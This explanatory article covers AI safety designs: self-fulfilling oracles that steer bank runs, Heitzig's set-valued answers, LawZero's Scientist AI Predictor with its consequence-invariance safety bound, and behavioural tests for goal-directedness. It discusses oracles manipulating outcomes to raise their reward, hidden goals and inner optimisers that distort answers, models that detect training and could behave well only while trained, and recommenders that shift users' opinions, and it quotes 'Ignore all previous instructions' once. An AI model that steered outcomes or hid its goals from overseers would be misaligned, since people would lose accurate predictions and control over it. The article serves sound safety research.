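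Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't stop it from steering events. Suppose the newspaper's oracle can say only "yes" or "no" to whether there will be a run, and gets a reward of 1 for being right. Depositors treat "yes" as a forecast of 1 and "no" as a forecast of 0. If nobody read the answer, a run would be 30% likely. When people read it, "no" leaves the chance of a run at 30%, but "yes" raises it to 80%. The oracle therefore says "yes", because that answer will be right 80% of the time and "no" only 70%.

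Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The bank run question fails this test. Whether a question passes depends on how people will react to the answer, so users need to know something about that reaction before they can safely ask the question.

### Does the unread answer describe the wrong world?

The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 0.3 is correct only if nobody reads it. Once the newspaper prints it, the chance of a run is 0.45. Heitzig objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world". People who ask a question know that they will read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false. An editor who knew how depositors react could correct the forecast to 0.6, but she would then be doing the hardest part of the oracle's work.

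For some questions, though, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. A central bank deciding whether to guarantee deposits needs to know how likely a run is if nobody intervenes. If the bank reads the forecast and prevents the run, the forecast has been useful. Holtman argues that people who ask about risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. The start-up founder, by contrast, wants to know her chances given that she and her investors will read the answer, and the counterfactual oracle can't tell her that.

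Even for risks, a world where the oracle's answer is erased differs slightly from one without an oracle. If the newspaper leaves an empty box where the forecast usually appears, and depositors take this as a bad sign, the oracle's forecast will include the effect of the empty box.

Fornasiere and colleagues also use a counterfactual, but they would ask the system how likely the event would be if it output *q*, for several values of *q*. For the bank run, the correct replies are 0.45 if *q* is 0.3, 0.6 if *q* is 0.6, and 0.71 if *q* is 0.82. Each reply describes the effect of a possible forecast without committing anyone to publishing it. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies is an open problem. One difficulty is that the newspaper prints only one forecast at a time, so the outcome can't test the replies about the others.

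Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which forecast to publish to a scaffold that follows explicit criteria people can audit. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold selects one of them. If none is, it can publish the one closest to being self-consistent.

The criterion a scaffold uses to choose a forecast can affect how much harm results. Suppose a central bank guarantees deposits whenever the published chance of a run reaches 50%. In whole percentages, the forecast closest to being self-consistent is 49%, which leads to a 70% chance of a run, an error of 21 points. Publishing 50% triggers the guarantee and cuts the chance of a run to 10%, an error of 40 points. A scaffold that minimises error would therefore publish 49%, while one that minimises harm would choose a forecast that triggers the guarantee.

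### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of the event after the oracle reports the set *C*. Then *f*(*C*) should lie in *C*, but more than one set can meet this requirement. For the start-up, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet it, and neither is smaller than the other. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

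Heitzig therefore requires that

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

Here *C*′ is any part of the answer that readers might act on. Whichever part they choose, the set must contain the resulting probability of the event, so no reading can make the answer wrong. The set must also contain only probabilities that some reading would bring about. *C*′ can be empty, which corresponds to the oracle declining to answer, so the set always includes the probability of the event without an answer.

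Several sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them is contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem from order theory guarantees this because enlarging *C* can add possible readings but never removes any. The designers specify in advance that the oracle reports this smallest set, so the oracle has no choice to make.

For the bank run, suppose depositors react to the highest probability in the set, so *f*(*C*) is 0.3 plus half that probability. The calculation starts from the empty set, which gives 0.3. The possible readings of {0.3} give 0.3 and 0.45, and later rounds add 0.525, 0.5625 and so on. The smallest set consists of these numbers and their limit, 0.6.

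An endless list is awkward to print, so Heitzig restricts simple answers to intervals. Filling the gaps in the list gives the interval from 0.3 to 0.6. The newspaper would reach the same numbers by publishing a forecast and retraining on the results, but here a program calculates them before the newspaper publishes anything. If the program rounds up to two decimal places, the top of the interval rises from 0.30 to 0.45, 0.53, 0.57, 0.59 and finally 0.60, where it stops. The interval does not fully meet the original requirement, because it contains values such as 0.4 that no reading would produce.

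Heitzig proves that one end of the interval is always the chance of the event without an answer, and the other is the self-consistent forecast that repeated retraining would reach from there. The proof assumes that the chance of the event changes continuously with a single forecast and never falls when the forecast rises. It also assumes that the reaction to an interval always stays within the range of reactions to its individual values. Depositors who react to the middle of the interval would therefore get the same answer, 0.3 to 0.6, but the chance of a run would be 52.5% instead of 60%.

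| What the newspaper prints | How the system arrived at it | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No forecast | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | Counterfactual oracle | 0.45 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Smallest self-consistent interval, if depositors react to the top | 0.60 |
| 0.82 | Log loss on published forecasts | 0.71 |
| "Yes" | Low-bandwidth oracle with a reward for being right | 0.80 |

Unlike the counterfactual forecast, the interval contains the true chance of a run, but it also leads to more runs. Neither design rewards the oracle for causing them. An editor who chose the interval for its accuracy would accept a higher risk of a run, perhaps without noticing. But a central bank could learn from the interval that publishing a forecast could double the risk, which it couldn't learn from 0.3 or 0.6 alone.

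### What a fixed rule leaves to the designers

In Heitzig's start-up example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. A forecast that starts at 0.4 drifts downwards, so the smallest set includes 0.1 and some higher values up to 0.4, but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The founder would therefore never learn that a high forecast could also have come true.

Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every self-consistent forecast, and its answer is a range from 0.1 to 0.9. This range treats success and failure evenly but is too wide to guide many decisions. The uncertainty unsettles founders and investors who see it, so the company ends up with about a 41% chance of success. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. The designers make that choice instead of the oracle, which is safer because other people can inspect their rule,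 but the choice still affects what happens to the company.

The method also needs a way to learn *f*. Heitzig would train a network to predict what follows each hypothetical report and score it for accuracy on the report that the newspaper prints. A separate search would choose the report, and training would never adjust the network for its effect on that choice. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this network learns from published answers, so the method doesn't require erasing any. But the search also depends on the network's predictions about unpublished reports, and those predictions go untested.

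The reward for influence can also return if people choose among finished networks by their track records, as the editor did when she compared forecasting programs in ten towns. A network that overstates depositors' reactions enough to put the top of the interval at 0.82 would tend to have a better record than an accurate one, even though its training never rewarded it for causing runs.

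## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

The central component of LawZero's design for the Scientist AI is the Predictor, *Q*, which takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). It keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues call it disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Selecting among trained networks can reward influence over outcomes even if their training didn't, so the design sets rules for everything that shapes the Predictor, from the form of the training data to the choice of which copy to keep.

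### Storing claims as observations

The Scientist AI's designers want to rewrite the Predictor's training text so that the Predictor does not imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. They call this step contextualization.

Suppose a company's incident log contains the line "Server 12 is leaking data". Contextualization turns it into "On 3 March, analyst A wrote in the incident log that server 12 was leaking data". The new record is true whether or not the server was leaking. Only direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record of who said what, where and when. Utterances that make no claim, such as "Hello!", can be recorded the same way.

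Whether the server was really leaking becomes a latent variable, something the data don't show directly and the Predictor has to infer. Suppose other evidence puts the chance of a leak at 10%. Suppose also that analyst A would write this line 80% of the time if there were a leak and 5% of the time if there weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a leak given the note is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

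If a second, equally reliable analyst checks the server independently and writes the same thing, the chance rises to about 97%. If a manager copies the first note into a report, the chance stays at 64%, because the manager would have copied the note whether or not it was true.

Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim. A Predictor trained on contextualized data should only learn more about the people who make it, provided it can infer that they aren't independent sources. LawZero expects some protection against hostile instructions for the same reason. The Predictor receives "Ignore all previous instructions" as the fact that somebody wrote those words, and it hasn't been trained to obey text.

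Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it. The plain-fact category is the most delicate part because an intruder who alters the traffic log, for example, could get a false measurement recorded as true. The researchers accept that rare errors will occur and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious predictions.

### The Bayesian target

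The calculation for server 12 took the analyst's reliability as given. The Predictor would have to infer that as well, together with everything else that might explain the records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* contextualized records. *P*₀ is the prior, a starting distribution over causal models of the world that gives shorter models more weight. The training loss *J*(*Q*) must be zero if *Q* equals *P*ₙ and positive otherwise.

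Nobody can calculate *P*ₙ for a dataset of this size, so training penalises inconsistencies between the Predictor's answers instead of comparing each answer with the correct one. If the Predictor assigned the 10%, 80% and 5% in the server example but put the chance of a leak given the note at 30%, its probabilities would contradict one another, which would add to the loss.

The prior and the data determine the posterior, with no separate step for choosing what to report. Bengio and colleagues also want to start from a network with random weights rather than an existing language model because, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain, a random network has no coherent goals. The ideal posterior has none either, so the remaining danger is that the network acquires goals during training.

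### The Explainer

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question. If the question is whether server 12 will send data to an outside address tonight, it might propose "An intruder controls server 12". If the Predictor then gives that statement a probability of 0.2, and the transfer a probability of 0.9 with an intruder and 0.1 without one, the estimated probability of a transfer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. With many statements there are too many combinations to add up, so the system samples some and averages the results. It can also show the user which statements it used.

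During training, the Explainer must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations for any record of somebody claiming X. Most records outside science and mathematics are communication acts, so without this requirement the Predictor would get little training in judging whether ordinary claims are true. The Predictor assigns "X is true" a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the truth of X helps to explain the record.

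Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only of the Predictor. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. Probability theory partly supports them. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, averaging over any statement would give the same answer, so a biased choice of statements could do no harm. Real networks are not perfectly consistent, and the choice of statements matters most where their probabilities are least consistent.

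### What training may not reward

Consequence invariance requires that training never reward or select a Predictor for the downstream effects of its outputs. This rules out several common practices.

- Reinforcement learning may not reward the Predictor for what happens after its answers, and this includes the approval of users or raters.
- Engineers may not choose among checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in training) by how large their errors were after deployment. They may use only measurements on the fixed dataset.
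- Training may not adjust the Predictor for the effects it expects its own published answers to have, even if nobody ever publishes them.
- Outcomes that follow the Predictor's answers may not go back into the training run that produced it. They may enter a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary records.

The ban on training the predictor on errors it makes after deployment removes the reward for steering outcomes that it had in the bank run. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, warned that training to reduce future errors would also reward biased predictions that persuade engineers to provide more computing power.

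The Predictor can still forecast consequences, as in the counterfactual queries about the bank run. Training may penalise it because such a forecast is inaccurate relative to *P*ₙ, but not because the consequence would be bad.

The rule covers only a single training run. If a laboratory later compared several training recipes by how often their published forecasts came true and kept the best one, it would again be selecting for influence on outcomes.

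### A symmetry in place of a list

A list of banned practices may miss some, so Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider every way of shuffling possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails for all future coin flips. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the futures and the questions are shuffled together. The posterior *P*ₙ meets this definition because it depends only on the past and the prior, which the shuffle doesn't change.

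The definition excludes a predictor that chooses among accurate forecasts to steer the outcome. In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual probability. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

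The situation is the same if left and right are exchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a move to the right at +5 the same probability as a move to the left at −5. The steering predictor publishes a probability of 3/4 for a move to the right at both points. This implies a probability of 1/4 for a move to the left at −5, so the steering predictor is not consequence-invariant.

A predictor that always steered the marker back to 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether they move the outcome in question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the property is hard to test from a system's answers alone. They require it of the training process because a half-trained network makes asymmetric errors and will almost certainly violate it.

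### The safety bound

The main theorem concerns Predictors that do not yet match *P*ₙ exactly because their training is incomplete. The designers specify a harmful event *H*, such as the system escaping human oversight. The Predictor is dangerous if publishing its answers, subject to the guardrail, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit the designers have set, compared with withholding every answer.

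The proof groups Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Two quantities then matter.

- *R*_shell describes random networks before training. In each band, some fraction of them is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest such fraction.
- *C*_bad describes what training does to those fractions. It is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band.

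At every step of training,

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous fraction in each band by at most *C*_bad, so the fraction afterwards is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper limit.

For example, if one Predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band and training can increase that fraction at most a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. If training can increase it a millionfold, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

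Accurate Predictors, like dangerous ones, are extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it is designed to reduce the loss. Comparing Predictors only within a band of similar losses excludes this effect, so the comparison tests whether training favours dangerous Predictors over equally accurate alternatives.

### Why the dangerous fraction might be tiny

Bengio illustrates the rarity of goal-directed behaviour with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Yet AlphaGo learned to win, because its training rewarded winning. Rarity is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, and the argument also requires that training not favour the rare behaviour.

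The paper applies the same reasoning to a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through the guardrail. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

The estimate in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so one flaw can produce thousands of similar errors. Suppose one Predictor in a million has learned to underrate slow psychological harm in general. The dangerous fraction is then at least one in a million, however many replies a dangerous Predictor has to misjudge. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't require independence and that the numbers are only illustrative.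 But without independence, the example gives no reason to expect a particular size for *R*_shell.

An appendix offers a geometric argument instead. In its simplest version, each Predictor in a band differs from *P*ₙ by an error of the same size that points in a random direction in *d* dimensions. The Predictor is dangerous if at least a share *v* of the error's squared length lies in *m* particular dimensions that matter for the harm. When *v* is greater than *m*/*d*, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most

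exp(−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))]), with *b* = *m*/*d*.

These values are again invented. If *d* = 10,000, *m* = 100 and *v* = 0.1, a typical error has 1% of its squared length in the harmful dimensions, and the fraction of errors with at least 10% there is below 10^−313.

The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training has no direct information about which Predictors are dangerous. It could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something the training program does respond to, such as the shape of the loss near a particular network. According to the main text, *C*_bad should be small, but the appendix allows its logarithm to be on the order of *m*. If *m* is 100, *C*_bad could be about 10^43. Multiplying it by the geometric estimate of the dangerous fraction would still give a negligible result, but only because that estimate is far smaller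 than 10^-43.

So the conclusion depends mainly on the geometry. According to the paper, the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the weights can vary widely with little change in the loss. A general tendency to underrate one kind of harm might be such a direction if few training questions cover that harm. The design reserves a minimum share of the training questions for safety, which is meant to prevent this.

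### What the paper proves and what it assumes

Bengio and colleagues label formal results as theorems and propositions, and informal ones as claims, arguments and assumptions. The safety case needs both kinds.

| Step | Status | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| *P*ₙ is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions | None needed |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell | Proved, if training increases the dangerous fraction by at most *C*_bad | None needed |
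| The product is small | Argued | Search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses |
| Statements in factual form keep their intended meaning | Argued | Compare answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
| The trained network approaches *P*ₙ on the questions people ask | Assumed | Measure how often it is confident without good reason |
| Publishing the answers of *P*ₙ itself, behind the guardrail, is safe | Assumed | Examine each harm and each deployment separately |

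The searches in the third row could refute the argument by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, which would show that *R*_shell is large. Finding none would not confirm the argument, because the search might just have been poor.

The last assumption is necessary because the guardrail checks each answer separately. Suppose it blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05 or more. A thousand answers that each add 0.01 would all pass, but together they could add 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The paper suggests a risk budget for the whole deployment and leaves the details to future work.

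Readers who doubt the claim about *C*_bad can rely on a simpler result. If training approaches *P*ₙ and the last assumption in the table holds, the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computing power. This result does not guarantee the safety of a network trained with limited computing power, which includes every real network.

The argument covers only harm that comes from goals hidden in the Predictor. It excludes harm from people who misuse honest predictions, uncoordinated honest errors, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result, and it doesn't address users who search for questions the Predictor gets wrong. It measures danger by the probabilities in *P*ₙ, so a hazard that the data don't reveal wouldn't make a Predictor count as dangerous. LawZero's *An AI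 that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Would it be accurate?

The most basic doubt is that, inside the network, "X is true" might come to mean "a careful expert would say X", when the designers intend it to mean that X is actually true. The two meanings explain most records equally well and differ only where experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single meaning has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and many independent sources at once, and that any hidden alternative would make the explanation longer and therefore less probable.

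When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio pointed to the meanings of latent variables. He said he couldn't completely rule out that they would drift, and suggested testing whether they match those of an ordinary language model. This test could catch gross misreadings, but an ordinary language model learned its meanings from what people write, so agreement with it wouldn't show whether a variable represents the truth or what experts would say.

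A second objection is that *P*ₙ is impossible to compute and real data are finite. Bengio and colleagues agree that their accuracy results hold only in the limit as data and computing power grow. Bengio claims a one-sided guarantee in the same limit, under which the Predictor may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but users can trust its confident answers. He extends this to uncertain events by asking about the probability itself. "There will be a breach" has no definite answer today, but "*P*ₙ gives a breach a probability between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false. With finite data and computing power, though, the Predictor will give confident wrong answers to some questions, and a determined attacker will look for those questions.

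Observation can't settle some causal questions, because two theories may fit the same records and differ only in what would happen if somebody intervened. A system that never experiments seems to be at a disadvantage on these questions, which is close to Gwern's argument that agents learn better. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this limitation. Their system would average over both theories and have no drive to find out which is right. It could still learn from experiments that people have already run, and Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding scaffold to gather more information under explicit rules.

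The Predictor can learn who said that torture is wrong, but the researchers do not guarantee that it would converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing.

### Could it still acquire a goal?

Training that rewards only accuracy might produce a goal-seeking process, called an inner optimiser, inside the network. This process could answer accurately in most cases and distort its answers only when that served its goal.

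Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound still covers this case, because it counts dangerous Predictors regardless of what makes them dangerous. To bring about *H*, the process would have to underestimate harm on many guardrail questions, and every departure from *P*ₙ adds to the loss. The Explainer is a second obstacle, because if the Predictor has to reason through statements in plain language, it needs a chain of false probabilities to support a false conclusion, and auditors can read that chain.

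This answers the objection only if dangerous Predictors are as rare as the paper supposes. An inner optimiser is the clearest example of a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors, so multiplying the probabilities of separate errors doesn't show that inner optimisers are rare. The reply about the loss is stronger, but it depends on how often training includes questions that the optimiser would answer misleadingly.

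A network may also contain knowledge that it never expresses in words. The problem of getting a model to output that knowledge, and not just what a person would say, is called eliciting latent knowledge (the ELK of Bengio's title). Bengio and colleagues say their design solves it only in part, because knowledge that the network can't express as a statement would never reach the Explainer.

### Would anyone use it?

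In April 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the practical objections to Bengio. One is that companies want agents, and this system isn't one. Critics also expect the system to arrive too late, because frontier models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

Bengio answered that a non-agentic predictor can help early, as a guardrail on agents that other companies build. The next step would be an agent that uses the Predictor's estimates to choose actions that achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal. He believes that a modified form of training can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The published safety case doesn't cover this, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research.

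Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that the design might be more capable than current models, since companies would then presumably invest in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already have. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the design is more capable. Testing that would require training a system and comparing it with existing ones.

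Cost is a serious obstacle to building such a predictor. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview, but a frontier model would cost billions. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments added 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

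### What LawZero has measured

The measurements on LawZero's research page come from existing language models, not from a trained Scientist AI Predictor. While a model read one sentence, the researchers masked some of its internal activations or added random noise to them. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy.

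The models could also learn to tell masking from noise using examples in the prompt. One model, Qwen3-32B, could tell them apart without examples, and was more accurate when the disturbance was stronger. Swapping the labels in the examples made it less accurate, which suggests that it already associated each disturbance with the right name.

Engineers have used masking during training and sometimes add noise when a finished model is running, so a network that can tell the two apart might be able to tell whether it is in training. A hidden goal would be most dangerous in a network that could use this information to behave well only while it was being trained. The experiment shows that models can detect the difference, but not that any model uses it in this way.

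In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the Scientist AI as work in progress, with tests of each component planned at increasing scales. A relatively cheap first test would be to continue training an existing language model with contextualized data and the new loss. Bengio and colleagues say this could provide evidence about how its safety and accuracy compare with those of ordinary models. But the model would begin with whatever goals it had learned from imitating people, so the result would be weak evidence for or against the argument that assumes training starts from random weights.

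## Formal tests for whether a system pursues a goal

LawZero's safety case assumes that hidden goals are very rare among accurate Predictors. To check this on a real network, auditors need a way to recognise a goal, but nobody can yet identify a goal by reading billions of weights. Several groups have therefore proposed tests based on behaviour, most of which start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

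### The intentional stance

Dennett pointed out that people can explain the same system in different ways. From the physical stance, they predict its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as being that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, a goal need not be a component that an engineer could locate and remove.

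*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which maps a board position to a move, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" fits in a sentence.

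Like the thermostat, the blocking monitor can be described as following a rule, "cut connections above a 1% chance of attack", or as pursuing a goal, "minimise the expected cost of breaches and lockouts". Both descriptions predict exactly the same actions on the company's network, so watching the monitor there gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Device or agent?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. Let *x* be the inputs a system has received and *y* its outputs. A device hypothesis is a rule *d* that gives the probability of each output from what came before it. An agent hypothesis is a utility function *u* with a policy π*ᵤ* that usually takes the best action for *u*. Each hypothesis has a prior weight *w*, and averaging over each kind gives two predictions of the same outputs:

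- *M*_device(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*d*) *d*(*y* | *x*)
- *M*_agent(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*u*) π*ᵤ*(*y* | *x*)

If the system is equally likely to be a device or an agent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_agent(*y* | *x*) / (*M*_agent(*y* | *x*) + *M*_device(*y* | *x*)).

In one experiment, the system being tested is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing four coloured balloons. A device's next move can depend only on its last move and on what is in front of it: a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. These inputs have 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible deterministic rules. There are only four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon. An agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε, so a system that makes mistakes can still count as an agent.

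The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of hypothesis gave to the triangle's path. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
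| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds are higher still for the detour to the blue balloon. That balloon is hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it is unlikely to be an accident.

For random moves, the 92% probability assigned to devices means only that they explained the moves better than agents did, because the formula divides all the probability between the two. Both kinds of hypothesis scored worse than simply giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, which would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6.

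The result also depends on which hypotheses the test includes. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching it. Agent hypotheses with fixed goals scored 92.1 and device hypotheses scored 64.5. Lower scores are better, so the triangle counted as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score for the same moves improved to 30.3, and the triangle counted as an agent.

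The verdict would still depend on the observer even with a longer list of hypotheses. Suppose the device hypotheses include every possible computer program, with shorter programs getting more weight. One of these programs can take any utility function and calculate the best action for it. Every agent can then also be described as a device, and the description is longer only by the length of that program, so the agent hypotheses can never have more than a fixed advantage. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. They accept that the answer depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

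### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper argues that a test shouldn't consider only what a system actually does, because a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a device designed for the job. If somebody widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same, but a plumber who knew about the change would choose a bigger plug.

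Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

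and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. It should therefore go right.

The experimenter then intervenes and lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, so that going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that pursues cheese will switch to going left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will keep turning right. The two mice behaved identically before the intervention, so observation alone could not have distinguished them.

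Further interventions show what the mouse's goal is. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should aim left to end up on the right. This might suggest that it wants to be in the right-hand square. To test this, the experimenter can give out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also disconnect the mouse's choice from all its effects. If the choice still varies with the location of the cheese, the mouse isn't making that choice in order to get the cheese.

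A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Once its weights stop changing, the policy usually can't adapt to a new environment, but retraining it there would produce a different policy. They argue that tests for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

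The network monitors show the difference. Suppose a faulty update reverses the firewall's commands, so that "block" opens a connection and "pass" closes it.

- The blocking monitor keeps sending "block" to suspected intruders, so it fails alone. If the engineers had trained it by reward, training it again with the faulty firewall would reverse its outputs, so it passes together with its training.
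- The scoring monitor fails even together with its training, because the faulty firewall doesn't change the fixed record that the monitor learns from.
- The investigating monitor might pass alone. It reads the results of its commands, so it could notice the reversal and change its commands without any change to its weights.

If the test includes the process that created a system, nearly everything people design on purpose counts as part of an agent. A hammer would count, because its designers would have made it differently if nails worked differently. Testing a system both with and without its creation process is useful, since the two results bear on different risks. A frozen policy that fails the test without its training process won't find a way around a safeguard it has never encountered, but retraining it with the safeguard in place might produce a policy that gets around it.

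### A predictor can pass too

Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design. The critic predicts the reward that each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Their procedure identifies both as agents. The actor's goal is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's goal is a small difference between its prediction and the actual reward.

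The critic counts as an agent even though it only makes predictions, because training would give it different predictions if actions led to different rewards. A weather model that engineers retrain on new data would also count as an agent, with accuracy as its goal. The test therefore distinguishes predictors from other agents only if the experimenter also checks which goal the test identifies.

The example also shows that a diagram can easily hide an agent. The system as a whole tries to influence the reward, but someone who treated the actor as machinery and the critic as the only agent would conclude that nothing in it does. An accurate predictor inside a scaffold that acts on the predictor's highest estimate has the same structure, so an auditor who tests only the predictor will miss the agent that the two form together.

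Similar diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues used to explain the counterfactual oracle, can mislead in another way. One proposal for making news recommenders safer was to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. On a diagram, this seemed to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. But the diagram didn't show that the recommender adapts to its influence on users if engineers build the model from past clicks. Any change in how articles affect opinions then changes the model's predictions and, through them, the recommendations.

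The test's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model left out the cheese, the test would identify being in a particular square as the mouse's goal. It also treats a person and a robot as one agent if they share a goal. To guarantee correct results, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent learns about each intervention and responds optimally, which few real systems do.

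### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues object that the adaptation test gives only a yes-or-no result. That result can also depend on whether the modeller represents certain causes as separate variables, even when the system itself is the same. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

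Pursuing a goal doesn't require perfect competence, so the measure considers every level of success the system could achieve. For each level, it takes the policy that reaches it with as much randomness as possible. When a system makes one choice, these policies have the form

π′(*d* | *s*) ∝ e^(β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]),

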